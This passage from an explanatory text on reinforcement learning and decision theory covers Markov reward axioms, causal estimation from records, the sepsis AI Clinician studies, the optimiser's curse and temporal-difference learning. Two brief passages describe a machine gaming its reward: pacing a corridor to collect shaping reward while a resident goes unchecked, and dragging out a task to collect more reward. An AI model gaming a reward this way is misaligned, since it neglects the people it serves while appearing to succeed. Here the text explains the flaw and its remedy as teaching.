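
where h·t is the history h followed by the step t. Suppose the utility is 0 at the start, 0.3 after the first step, 0.1 after the second and 0.6 after the third. The rewards are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, and they add up to 0.6, the utility of the whole history. The utilities in between always cancel, so a machine that maximises its expected return also maximises expected utility.

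Calculating rewards this way saves the designer no work, because she first needs the utility of every history. If the machine makes ten rounds a night and on each one either checks on the resident or doesn't, a night has 1,024 possible histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step needs 20 numbers, one for each act at each round. Researchers call such rewards Markov, and most reinforcement learning uses them.

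### The fifth axiom

Markov rewards require a further axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Its simplest version is about coin tosses. Suppose a resident will spend the next hour either reading the paper or waiting in a corridor, and a nurse may take a blood sample first. Compare two gambles:

- On heads she gives the blood sample and then reads the paper. On tails she waits in the corridor.
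- On heads she reads the paper. On tails she gives the blood sample and then waits in the corridor.

Both gambles give her an equal chance of the paper or the corridor, and a 50% chance of the blood sample. They differ only in whether the sample comes with the paper or with the corridor. The axiom requires her to be indifferent between them. If she would find the sample harder to bear with the corridor than with the paper, she won't be indifferent, and no plain sum of Markov rewards can fit her preferences.

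In the general version, a step can also make whatever follows it matter less. Each step t has a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1, and for any histories or lotteries A and B,

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

where t·A is the step t followed by A. In terms of utility, this means that putting t first multiplies the difference between A and B by γ(t). If γ(t) is 1, we get the coin tosses back. If it is 0, nothing after t matters.

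Bowling and colleagues prove that someone's preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where u is 0 for the empty history and its expected value ranks all lotteries as she does. For example, let the blood sample have a reward of −0.1 and a discount of 0.5, and let the paper and the corridor have utilities of 0.6 and 0.2. The sample followed by the paper then has a utility of −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2, and the sample followed by the corridor has a utility of 0. The difference between paper and corridor has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.2.

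The main step of the proof is short. The first four axioms supply u, and we can set the utility of the empty history to 0. Let r(t) be the utility of the history that consists of t alone. If A is the history h and B is the empty history, the fifth axiom becomes, after we multiply both sides by 1 + γ(t),

u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

which is the recursion. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

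They also give a way to measure the discount. By the recursion, the same step twice in a row has a utility of r(t)(1 + γ(t)), so γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. If one blood sample has a utility of −0.1 and two in a row have a utility of −0.19, the discount is 0.9. The number of comparisons needed depends on how many kinds of steps there are, not on the length of the histories.

Adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change the machine's decisions, but adding 1 to every reward favors longer histories, so the machine might drag out a task to collect more. The designer can therefore choose the unit of a Markov reward freely, but not its zero point.

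### Exactly one check a night

Suppose a resident wants the machine to check on her exactly once a night. She worries if it never comes and sleeps badly if it comes twice. The machine makes rounds at 1 a.m. and 4 a.m. Let a and b be the rewards for checking and skipping at 1 a.m., and c and d the rewards for checking and skipping at 4 a.m.

| 1 a.m. | 4 a.m. | Utility | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
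| Check | Check | 0 | a + c |
| Check | Skip | 1 | a + d |
| Skip | Check | 1 | b + c |
| Skip | Skip | 0 | b + d |

The returns of the two good nights add up to a + b + c + d, as do the returns of the two bad nights, so the good nights can't both have higher returns than both bad ones. Discounts don't help either. After a check at 1 a.m., skipping at 4 a.m. must be better than checking, and after a skip it must be worse. A discount can shrink or remove the difference between checking and skipping, but can't reverse it.

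This is a version of an example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), in which a machine has two acts available and must take a different one in each of two states. In another example from the paper, a machine on a grid may move in any of four directions as long as it always moves in the same one. No Markov reward makes just those four policies best if the state records only the machine's position.

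By contrast, the goal of checking at least once can be expressed with a Markov reward, if the designer doesn't mind that some acceptable nights score higher than others. A reward of 1 for each check gives the four possible nights returns of 2, 1, 1 and 0, so every night with a check scores higher than the night without one.

We can fix the "exactly once" case by adding a bit to the state that records whether the machine has already checked tonight. The first check gets a reward of 1, a second check gets −1 and skipping gets 0, so the four returns are 0, 1, 1 and 0, as required. These rewards equal the changes in utility, but they now depend on one extra bit instead of the whole history. The machine also needs access to this bit. If a fall in another room makes it miss the 1 a.m. round, its decision at 4 a.m. has to take that into account.

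In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) finds the smallest memory that suffices when the number of periods is finite. Two histories can share a memory value if they have led to the same present situation, the person is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and both conditions still hold after any further step added to both histories. Eight rounds a night produce 256 possible records by morning, but the memory needs only three values: no check, one check, and more than one.

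Other goals need far more memory. If every detail of the past affects how good the future is, the system must remember the whole history, and the designer must again assign a utility to every possible night.

### How much may the past matter?

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) expresses the requirement more directly. Under its memorylessness axiom, the past cannot change which of two futures is better. The resident who wants exactly one check violates this axiom. If preferences satisfy memorylessness and the first four axioms, each step has a reward and a positive multiplier for everything after it. Bowling and colleagues show that memorylessness is equivalent to their fifth axiom without the upper limit of 1 on γ(t).

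A stronger axiom called additivity sets every multiplier to 1, so the return is a plain sum. If only the starting and final states matter, as in chess but not in figure skating, the utility of a history is the difference between two numbers, one for each state.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also note that the reward hypothesis is trivially true if a goal is just one policy that always does the same thing in the same state, because the designer can give 1 for every act that follows the policy and −1 for every other act. The difficulties come from goals that compare many policies, or accept several and reject the rest. Abel and colleagues provide a fast algorithm that finds a Markov reward for such a goal or determines that none exists. They tested it on random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, typically with four states and three acts, and in nearly every setting some sets had no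 suitable reward. They also show that two environments can each have a suitable reward for the same task while no single reward works in both. An engineer who tunes a reward in one care home may therefore need a different reward in the next.

Much reinforcement learning uses the same discount at every step, though neither memorylessness nor temporal γ-indifference requires it. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives an example in which someone walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths. The low path has a utility of 100, the middle one 0 and the high one 50, and the walker can jump down but never climb up. These utilities look reasonable, but no fixed discount fits both them and the utilities Pitis assigns to routes that switch paths. With a discount of 0.9, rewards that fit the best route from each path give the high path a utility of −30 and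 the middle path −20, reversing their order.

Pitis derives a discount that depends on the state and the action, and can exceed 1 at some steps as long as rewards in the distant future eventually fade. He also proves that there is always a reward with a fixed discount that gives the correct best policy and the correct value for that policy. But this reward may rank the other policies wrongly, which matters because a learning machine may never find the best one.

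### Goals that don't fit on one scale

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object that writing down a Markov reward forces a designer's goal to satisfy all five axioms, whether or not they suit it. Completeness rules out incomparable values, but there may be no common measure for happiness and justice, or for a walk on the beach and breakfast. Independence rules out some attitudes to risk, including those behind the common answers to the Allais choices. Abel and colleagues recommend that researchers stay aware of what a reward leaves out and remain open to other ways of describing goals.

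This objection applies to expected utility as much as to rewards. Someone who accepts a utility function for whole nights has already accepted completeness and independence, and only the fifth axiom is specific to running totals. A designer who rejects completeness could use a set of reward functions, as Aumann used a set of utility functions, but would still need a rule for choosing when the functions rank options differently.

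Bowling and colleagues reply to a related objection, that people are irrational, by separating the goals people express from how they pursue them. This reply works for slips and bad habits, but less well for the Allais choices, because many people stand by those after thinking them over.

A single reward can cover several objectives, such as a taxi company's safety, punctuality and energy use, if the company is willing to trade them off at fixed rates. The reward is then a weighted sum of the three. A single reward fails when one objective has absolute priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* adds an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of a particular unsafe outcome makes a lottery worse than every safe one. This violates continuity. Each step then has a safety reward and a second reward, and the second total counts only when the safety totals tie. A recursion like the one above still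 holds, with a matrix in place of the discount.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that no formula can merge the two totals into one number and keep safety's absolute priority. Each possible safety total would need its own interval on the number line, with no overlaps. Every interval contains a fraction, but there are more possible safety totals than fractions, so the intervals cannot all fit. Absolute priority also causes a practical problem. Almost everything a care-home machine does changes the chance of an injury slightly, so ties on safety would be rare and the resident's comfort would hardly ever affect a decision.

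Limits on averages cause a different failure. Suppose a home's machine must make residents as comfortable as possible while using at most one hour of staff time a night on average. Plan A uses one hour and gives a comfort score of 5. Plan B gives 8 but uses two hours, which exceeds the limit, so the machine must prefer A. Now mix each plan half and half with a plan that uses no staff time and gives no comfort. The mixture with A scores 2.5, while the mixture with B scores 4 and uses exactly one hour, so the machine now prefers B's mixture. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example that such limits can violate continuity too. The home may have a good reason for its limit, such as a budget, but no single reward can represent that limit.

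According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), several Markov rewards together can always characterise a given set of deterministic policies (those that involve no chance). For the resident who wants one check, we could keep one total that goes up by 1 with each check and another that goes down by 1, and accept a policy if the expected totals are at least 1 and −1 respectively. This needs no extra memory. But we would also accept a machine that tossed a coin before each of the two rounds to decide whether to check, because it would average one check a night. On half its nights, that machine would check twice or not at all.

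Bowling and colleagues also discuss a machine that dislikes variable returns. A coin toss first determines whether it receives a reward of 0 or 1, and then it chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If we score policies by the mean return minus three times the variance, always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward guarantees a return of 1 and scores 1, so the best policy has to remember the first reward. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and propose adding the past to the state. That lets the machine follow the best policy, but a reward still can't represent its preferences, because they also violate independence. Since the machine prefers 2 for certain to 1 for certain, independence requires it to prefer a coin toss between 1 and 2 to 1 for certain, but it prefers the certain 1.

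### What does a reward of 7 mean?

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to sentences. A reward of 7 or a return of 4.3 means nothing by itself. On their account, rewards are the syntax of a goal and the preferences they produce among policies are its meaning, so two different reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same preferences.

They use this distinction to compare eleven ways of writing goals down. They rate eight as able to express more than Markov rewards can, including limits on averages, strict priorities and formulas about the order of events. The rating for another of the eight, long-run average reward, is open to dispute because Bowling and colleagues treat it as a case of their theorem with every discount set to 1. Markov rewards remain popular largely because they make it easy to compute good policies.

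The distinction also helps with a common mistake. To speed up learning, an engineer might add a reward of 0.1 for every metre the machine moves towards the resident's room. If moving away carries no penalty, the machine can earn more by pacing up and down the corridor than by checking on her. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that extra rewards are guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if each one equals the change in some quantity that depends only on the situation, such as the distance to the room. Under this rule, the machine also loses 0.1 for every metre it moves away, so a trip up and down the corridor earns no extra reward.

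## How is expected utility estimated under stated conditions?

After a designer chooses utilities or rewards, someone still has to estimate the average utility of each act. In the ambulance example, the chance of a fracture was known, but a real care home is more likely to have a few years of records or a program that simulates what might happen. Either can produce a precise average of a different quantity from the one needed.

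### When staff called, and if they called

Suppose a home has records of 1,000 falls, 200 of which caused a fracture. The night staff are good at spotting fractures, so they called an ambulance for 90 per cent of the fractures and 10 per cent of the other falls. The utilities come from the original table.

| | Staff called | Staff waited |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 180 falls, utility 0.8 | 20 falls, utility 0.2 |
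| No fracture | 80 falls, utility 0.9 | 720 falls, utility 1 |

The average utility was (180 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.9)/260, or about 0.83, when staff called, and about 0.98 when they waited. A program that chose the action with the higher average would always wait. But 69 per cent of residents had a fracture when staff called, compared with 3 per cent when they waited, so the difference in average utility mostly reflects the harm from fractures.

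The machine needs to know what the average would be if it called for everyone, and what it would be if it waited for everyone. Statisticians write the first as E[U | do(call)], where "do" marks an act that someone imposes regardless of the resident's condition. The average among cases where staff chose to call is E[U | call]. We can get from the records to the first quantity by averaging within each state and then weighting the states by how common they are among all falls:

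E[U | do(A)] = Σ P(s) × E[U | A, s]

where s is the state, here fracture or no fracture. This recovers the original scores of 0.88 for calling and 0.84 for waiting, so the machine should call. The raw averages use the same four utilities but weight them by P(s | A), the frequency of each state among the residents for whom staff chose that act.

A second method, which will be useful later, weights each case by 1/p, where p is the probability that staff would choose that act in that state. The 180 fractures for which staff called count as 180/0.9 = 200, and the 80 needless calls count as 80/0.1 = 800. The weighted average is again 0.88.

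Both methods assume that the records include every confounder, that is, every factor that affected both the staff's decision and the outcome. Suppose the home never recorded the X-ray results, only whether the resident complained of pain, as 90 per cent of those with fractures did and 20 per cent of those without. Adjusting for pain instead of fracture gives 0.85 for calling and 0.97 for waiting. These estimates are closer to the truth than the raw averages but still favour the wrong act. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, point out that statistics alone can't establish that the data include all the confounders. Someone who knows how the staff decide has to judge whether they do.

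Staff must also have tried both acts in each state. If they had called for every fracture, the records would contain no information about fractures left until morning, and no formula could make up for that. And "call" has to mean the same thing in the records as it will for the machine. If a nurse who called also stayed with the resident until the ambulance came, some of the benefit may have come from the nurse's presence. A trial that chose between the acts at random would remove confounding, but few homes would agree to one for suspected broken hips.

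Evidential decision theorists can avoid the misleading 0.83 and 0.98 by asking how likely a fracture is given everything this machine has observed and its decision to call. If the machine decides only from its sensor readings, its decision is no further evidence about the hip once we know the readings, so both schools score calling at 0.88. They disagree about Newcomb's problem, where the choice remains evidence about what is in the closed box. With a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time, players who take only the closed box win $900,000 on average, while those who take both win $101,000. Evidential theorists think these are the right averages to compare. Causal theorists reply that the money is already in place, so each player who took one box would have won $1,000 more by taking both.

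### How many simulated nights are enough?

In each run, a simulator uses random draws to generate one possible night. It might draw whether the resident has a fracture, when a nurse next checks on them, and whether the bone shifts before morning, and then look up the utility of the outcome. The average utility over many runs estimates the expected utility of the act, even if there are too many possible nights to list.

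The usual measure of how far such an average is likely to be from the true value is its standard error, σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the utility in a single run and N is the number of runs. If only the fracture is random, σ is 0.04 for calling and 0.32 for waiting. With 100 independent runs of each act, the standard error of the gap between them is

√(0.04² + 0.32²) / √100 ≈ 0.03

The true gap is only 0.04, so about one simulation in ten would give waiting the higher estimated utility. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 1,000 runs per act, because ten times as many runs make the average only about three times as precise. Simulating both acts on the same falls reduces the original standard error slightly, from 0.032 to 0.028.

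More runs reduce only the error from random draws. If the chance of a fracture is really 0.1 and the simulator uses 0.2, a million runs will give values very close to 0.88 for calling and 0.84 for waiting, when the correct values are 0.89 and 0.92. The error is the same whether the 0.2 came from records, a nurse or a language model.

Rare disasters cause a different problem. Suppose that if the machine calls, the only night nurse leaves with the resident. There is then a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire in which fifty other residents die because nobody gets them out. (The chance is unrealistically high to keep the numbers short.) If the designer counts each death as a loss of 1, the risk of fire lowers the expected utility of calling by 0.05, to 0.83, so the machine should wait.

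A simulation of 100 runs has a 90 per cent chance of containing no fire, and one of 1,000 runs has a 37 per cent chance. Without a fire, the estimate for calling will be close to 0.88, and its standard error will look small because engineers normally calculate it from the same runs. If a single fire occurs in 100 runs, it lowers the estimate by 0.5, which is ten times the correct amount. The standard deviation of the loss from fire is about 1.6 per run, so a standard error of 0.01 requires about 25,000 runs.

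Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating the disaster more often than it would happen and then giving each run a weight to compensate. It relies on the identity

Σ p(o) U(o) = Σ q(o) × [p(o)/q(o)] × U(o)

where p(o) is the true probability of outcome o and q(o) is the probability the simulator uses. If we raise the chance of fire from 0.001 to 0.1, each fire gets a weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01 and counts as a loss of 0.5 instead of 50. The average loss is still 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, but about 225 runs now give the precision that took 25,000 before.

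The simulator must give some probability to every outcome that could really happen and affect the result. If q makes an important outcome rarer than it really is, a few runs get very large weights and dominate the average, which can make the estimate worse. The engineer still needs to know the true chance of a fire, since it appears in every weight.

### Judging a new treatment from old records

Importance sampling can also be used with records instead of a simulator. Suppose we want to know how patients would do under a policy that no hospital has tried. The old records show what happened under the doctors' own policy, so we give more weight to patients whom the doctors happened to treat as the new policy recommends. Gottesman and colleagues write the estimate as

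V = (1/N) Σ wₙRₙ

where Rₙ is the return of patient n. The weight wₙ is a product over all the decisions in that patient's stay:

wₙ = Π [ P(treatment | state, new policy) / P(treatment | state, doctors) ]

With a single decision, this is the same weighting as for the falls. With many decisions, the products can be zero for nearly every patient. If the new policy always recommends a single dose at each of 13 decisions, and doctors choose that dose half the time, only one patient in 8,192 receives the recommended treatment throughout, and everyone else gets a weight of zero.

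*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) is a well-known attempt at this. Sepsis is a severe infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the doses. The AI Clinician learned from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. Komorowski and colleagues divided each stay into four-hour steps, sorted the patients' measurements into 750 states, and combined five levels of each treatment into 25 possible acts. The reward was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died.

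The program first counted how often each treatment in each state led to each other state. It then calculated the value of every treatment:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

where s′ is the next state, R is the reward for reaching it, V is its value under the current policy and γ is the discount, set at 0.99. The program switched to the treatment with the highest value in each state, recalculated, and repeated this until the policy stopped changing. A neural network can learn such values when there are too many states for a table.

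Because there are only two final outcomes, choosing ±100 involves almost no judgment about utility. Without discounting, any two numbers that rank survival above death would give the same policy, the one with the best chance of survival. The reward is also the same for a full recovery and for survival with severe brain damage.

Komorowski and colleagues restricted the AI's policy to treatments that doctors had used reasonably often and tested it on 79,073 admissions at other American hospitals. They estimated a median value of 84.5 for the AI's policy and 56.9 for the doctors'. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the AI's recommendations. They said the AI needed clinical trials.

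Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in most of the original runs, a policy of giving no drugs at all scored higher than the doctors. They rebuilt the system with 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. Their version recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of fifteen hours.

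They attribute part of this to the weights. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts fully against the doctors, but it hardly counts against the AI if the AI would have treated that patient differently. Komorowski and colleagues had avoided weights of zero by assuming that the AI's policy gives its recommended dose 99 per cent of the time and shares the remaining 1 per cent among the other 24 doses. If that 1 per cent is shared equally, a single departure from the recommended dose still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would, assuming doctors chose both doses equally often. The four-hour steps can also cause errors. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and then recovers after a vasopressor within one step, the average will make it look as if the doctor gave the drug to someone with normal pressure.

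Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the AI Clinician paper, found similar problems in their own sepsis experiments. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had a weight above zero under the learned policy. These patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even under a policy of always choosing the doctors' most common treatment, only 167 patients had a weight above zero. By one method, the best policy was never to treat anyone. The patients who matched that policy had received neither treatment, mostly because they weren't very sick.

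Their learned policies also depended heavily on how they summarised the patients. When they repeated the sorting of measurements into 100 states from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26 per cent of treatments. The researchers recommend considering only treatments that doctors often use and always reporting how many patients effectively contribute to an estimate.

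*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) addressed a narrower question, which makes the weights less of a problem. The patients were already receiving one vasopressor, norepinephrine, and the only decision each hour was whether to start a second, vasopressin. The program learned from 3,608 patients in California, and the researchers tested it on others there and on 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. It would have started vasopressin in 87 per cent of the patients at those other hospitals, whereas doctors did so in 31 per cent. Its estimated reward exceeded the doctors' by 31 (95 per cent confidence interval 15 to 52). The odds of dying in hospital were 19 per cent lower when the doctors' decisions matched the program's.

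The researchers also checked for hidden confounders by testing whether following the rule predicted dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, which it shouldn't, and found no significant association. The E-value was 1.46, so an unrecorded factor could explain away the lower mortality if it were associated with both the treatment decision and death by a ratio of about 1.46. That is not a very strong association; in the ambulance records, for comparison, a fracture makes a call nine times as likely.

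The result also depends on choices about the reward, which combines death with blood pressure, organ function and other measurements. The association with mortality was no longer statistically significant when the researchers weighted these components equally, used two-hour steps, or lowered the discount from 0.99 to 0.95. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* uses another study of records to argue that outcomes depend on the severity of the shock rather than on fixed time limits. Kalimouttou and colleagues say their rule needs randomised trials before doctors use it at the bedside. Their study is much better evidence than the AI Clinician's original results, but it still relies on treatments that doctors chose rather than assigned at random.

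### Why the best-looking option disappoints

*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises one of Jeter and colleagues' worries about the sepsis programs. For severely ill patients, the treatments doctors use most have consistently low estimated values, while rarer treatments can have high but noisy ones. A program that picks the highest estimate will therefore tend to pick rare treatments whose estimates are too high by luck. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that the same overestimation occurs whenever someone chooses the option with the highest estimate, even if each estimate is right on average.

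Their proof is short. Let c be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is really best. The estimate for c is at least as high as the estimate for b, and the true value of c is no higher than that of b. So

estimate(c) − true(c) ≥ estimate(b) − true(b)

The right-hand side averages zero because the estimate for b is unbiased, so the left-hand side, the disappointment, must average zero or more.

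Suppose the machine compares ten equally good responses to a fall, and each estimate has independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The chance that a given estimate is less than 0.15 too high is about 0.933. The chance that this is true of all ten is 0.933¹⁰, or about one half. So about half the time, the highest estimate is more than 0.15 too high. On average, it is also too high by about 0.15, or 1.54 standard deviations. With three options the average would be 0.85 standard deviations, and with thirty about two. The gap between calling and waiting is only 0.04, so this overestimate can easily be larger than the differences the machine is trying to measure.

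The error is smaller when one option is clearly better than the rest. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures for this case because their original simulation made the error shrink too quickly as the gap between options grew. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22, and at three standard deviations apart it is 0.07. Errors shared by the options also matter less. If the machine underestimates the chance of a fracture, it will overrate both calling and waiting, which is less likely to make it choose the wrong act.

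Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, which describes how good such options usually are. If true values vary around a mean m with standard deviation s, and the estimate x has an error with standard deviation σ, both normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

m + [s² / (s² + σ²)] × (x − m)

The correction moves noisier estimates further toward the prior mean. Suppose the prior has mean m = 0.8 and standard deviation s = 0.1. If a common treatment has an estimate of 0.90 with a standard error of 0.02, its corrected value is about 0.896. If a rare treatment has an estimate of 0.95 with a standard error of 0.2, its corrected value is 0.83, so the program should choose the common treatment. If all the estimates were equally noisy and had the same prior, the correction would lower the highest estimate without changing which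 option ranked first.

Choosing the highest corrected estimate no longer leads to disappointment on average, because each corrected estimate is the average true value of an option given all the estimates, and the choice depends only on those estimates. In the example of ten equal options, s is 0, so all ten corrected estimates equal m and none is too high.

This works only if the prior is right, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where the prior is supposed to come from. One way to get it is to estimate it from the options themselves. If their estimates have a variance of 0.02 and measurement error accounts for 0.01 of it, the other 0.01 is real variation, so s is 0.1. With only ten options this value is a rough guess, but it is usually better than using the raw estimates, which amounts to assuming that s is infinite.

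Ben-Haim also discusses a method that needs no prior. The designer sets a minimum acceptable value and chooses the option whose estimate could be too high by the largest multiple of its typical error without the true value falling below that minimum. With a minimum of 0.75, the estimate for the common treatment can be off by 7.5 times its typical error and the estimate for the rare one by only 1 times, so the designer chooses the common treatment. With a minimum of 0.94, the estimate for the common treatment is below the minimum, so the designer chooses the rare one. The choice therefore depends on the designer's judgment of what value is acceptable instead of a judgment about how good treatments usually are.

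### When there is no average to estimate

All these methods assume that a finite expected utility exists. In the St Petersburg game, which Nicolas Bernoulli introduced in 1713, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars. The expected winnings are

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. Simulation doesn't help, because the average never settles. It tends to rise by about 10 each time we play a thousand times as many games, as longer and longer runs of tails turn up.

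The game is less of a puzzle when the prizes are in dollars, because each extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich. If utility is the base-2 logarithm of the winnings, the game has an expected utility of 2, the same as receiving $4 for certain. But if the prizes are 2ⁿ units of utility, the expected utility is infinite again, and a player should give up any finite amount of utility to play once.

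Other games have no expected value, not even an infinite one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Pasadena game, in which prizes alternate between gains and losses so that the terms of the expected value sum are 1, −½, ⅓, −¼ and so on. These terms add up to about 0.69 in that order, but they can add up to any number in a different order. The Altadena game pays a dollar more than the Pasadena game in every outcome, so it is clearly better, but expected utility theory can't compare the two. The philosopher Mark Colyvan suggests finding the difference in utility between two acts in each state and averaging those differences, instead of averaging each act separately. By that rule, the Altadena game is better by one dollar's worth of utility.

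Two simpler proposals would give such games a finite value. One is to bound utility. If no prize in the St Petersburg game could be worth more than 1,024 units, the game's expected utility would be 11. The other, which the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended, is to treat very small probabilities as zero. If a player ignored every outcome less likely than 1 in 1,000, the game would be worth 9.

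Both proposals can change ordinary decisions. The fire lowered the expected utility of calling an ambulance from 0.88 to 0.83, which made waiting the better act. Either proposal makes calling the better act again. Its expected utility rises to 0.86 if the designer limits the loss from any disaster to 20, and to 0.88 if she ignores probabilities below 1 in 500.

Bounded utility is compatible with all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Its drawback is that very large benefits hardly differ in utility. Suppose that saving n lives has a utility of 1 − e^(−n/1000), which never exceeds 1. An agent with this utility function would rather save 10,000 people for certain than have a 99.9 per cent chance of saving 20,000. Many people would consider this choice a serious mistake.

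Ignoring small probabilities doesn't limit how much lives can matter, but it violates independence. A quiet night is better than death, so by independence a certain quiet night should be better than a quiet night with a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Someone who ignores that chance must be indifferent between the two. The method also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, each ticket's chance of winning is small enough to ignore, though one of them must win. We could avoid this by grouping similar outcomes, but we would then need a rule for which ones are similar.

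Small risks also add up. If each call carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire and the machine ignores it every time, the chance of at least one fire over 1,000 calls is 63 per cent. The threshold could be applied to the machine's whole policy instead of to each call, but then whether the machine counts the risk of a fire tonight would depend on how many other nights the policy covers.

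## How does a neural network learn to output an expected value?

An engineer can train a neural network to output expected utilities even though no training example contains one. Each example records a situation, an act and the utility of the outcome. A needless ambulance trip has a utility of 0.9 and a trip for a resident with a fracture has a utility of 0.8, so no example records the expected utility of 0.88. Whether the network learns to output 0.88 depends on how its training loss penalizes errors.

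### Squared error gives the average

Suppose many examples share the same situation and act, and their utilities u have the average m. If the network outputs g for all of them, its average squared error is

E[(u − g)²] = E[(u − m)²] + 2(m − g)E[u − m] + (m − g)²

The middle term is zero because u equals m on average, and the first term doesn't depend on g. The error is therefore smallest when g = m. For the resident who gets an ambulance, an output of 0.88 has an average squared error of 0.0016, compared with 0.0020 for an output of 0.9, the most common outcome.

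The same argument applies separately to every situation and act, so the function with the lowest squared error is the conditional average E[U | situation, act]. In practice, the training data rarely contain the same situation twice. The network uses the same weights for all cases, so training on examples from similar residents moves its output towards their average. Its output can come close to the expected utility where the data contain many similar cases, but the proof doesn't cover cases unlike any in the data.

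Minimizing absolute error instead gives the median. Raising g slightly reduces the error on each example above g and increases it by the same amount on each example below, so the total error is smallest when as many examples lie above g as below. Suppose an act has a 99 per cent chance of a utility of 1 and a 1 per cent chance of −1000. Its expected utility is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, but its median is 1. A machine trained with absolute error would choose this act over one that gives 0 for certain, even if the bad outcome were a thousand times worse.

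A network trained with squared error has the same problem with rare disasters as a short simulation. It learns a value of 1 from 100 examples without a disaster, and about −19 from 100 examples that include two.

### Learning from the next estimate

In a task with many steps, an engineer could wait for the end of each run and train the network on the return. These returns vary a lot because each one adds up many chance events. Temporal-difference learning updates the estimate after every step instead. It relies on the Bellman equation, which for a fixed way of behaving is

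V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

where V(s) is the value of state s, r is the next reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount. The AI Clinician solved an equation of this kind with probabilities counted from hospital records. Temporal-difference learning needs no counts. After each step the program makes the change

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where the learning rate η is the fraction of the gap that it closes.

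Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example with three states in a line. Moving down from state 3 reaches a goal and earns a reward of 1, and no other move earns anything. Suppose the discount is 0.9, the learning rate is 1, all three estimates start at 0, and the agent always moves down from state 1.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
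| After run 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first run, when the agent leaves states 1 and 2, the estimates for the states after them are still 0, so only the estimate for state 3 changes. Each later run carries the reward back one more state. The final values satisfy the Bellman equation, and further runs don't change them.

If the goal gives a reward of 1 only 80 per cent of the time, a learning rate of 1 makes the estimate for state 3 jump between 0 and 1. A rate of 0.01 keeps it near 0.8, and the estimates for the other two states settle near 0.72 and 0.65.

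To choose between acts, a machine needs a value Q(s, a) for each act in each state. Q-learning learns these values by moving Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which assumes that the machine will take the best-looking act next. The maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, which is the optimiser's curse again. In another of Murphy's examples, a machine can end the game with 0 or enter a state with many acts whose rewards average −0.1, with a standard deviation of 1. After a few tries, some of those acts seem by luck to have positive average rewards, so the machine enters. The overestimate also spreads to earlier states, because their training targets include it. Double Q-learning reduces the overestimate by keeping two sets of estimates, one to pick the act and the other to value it.

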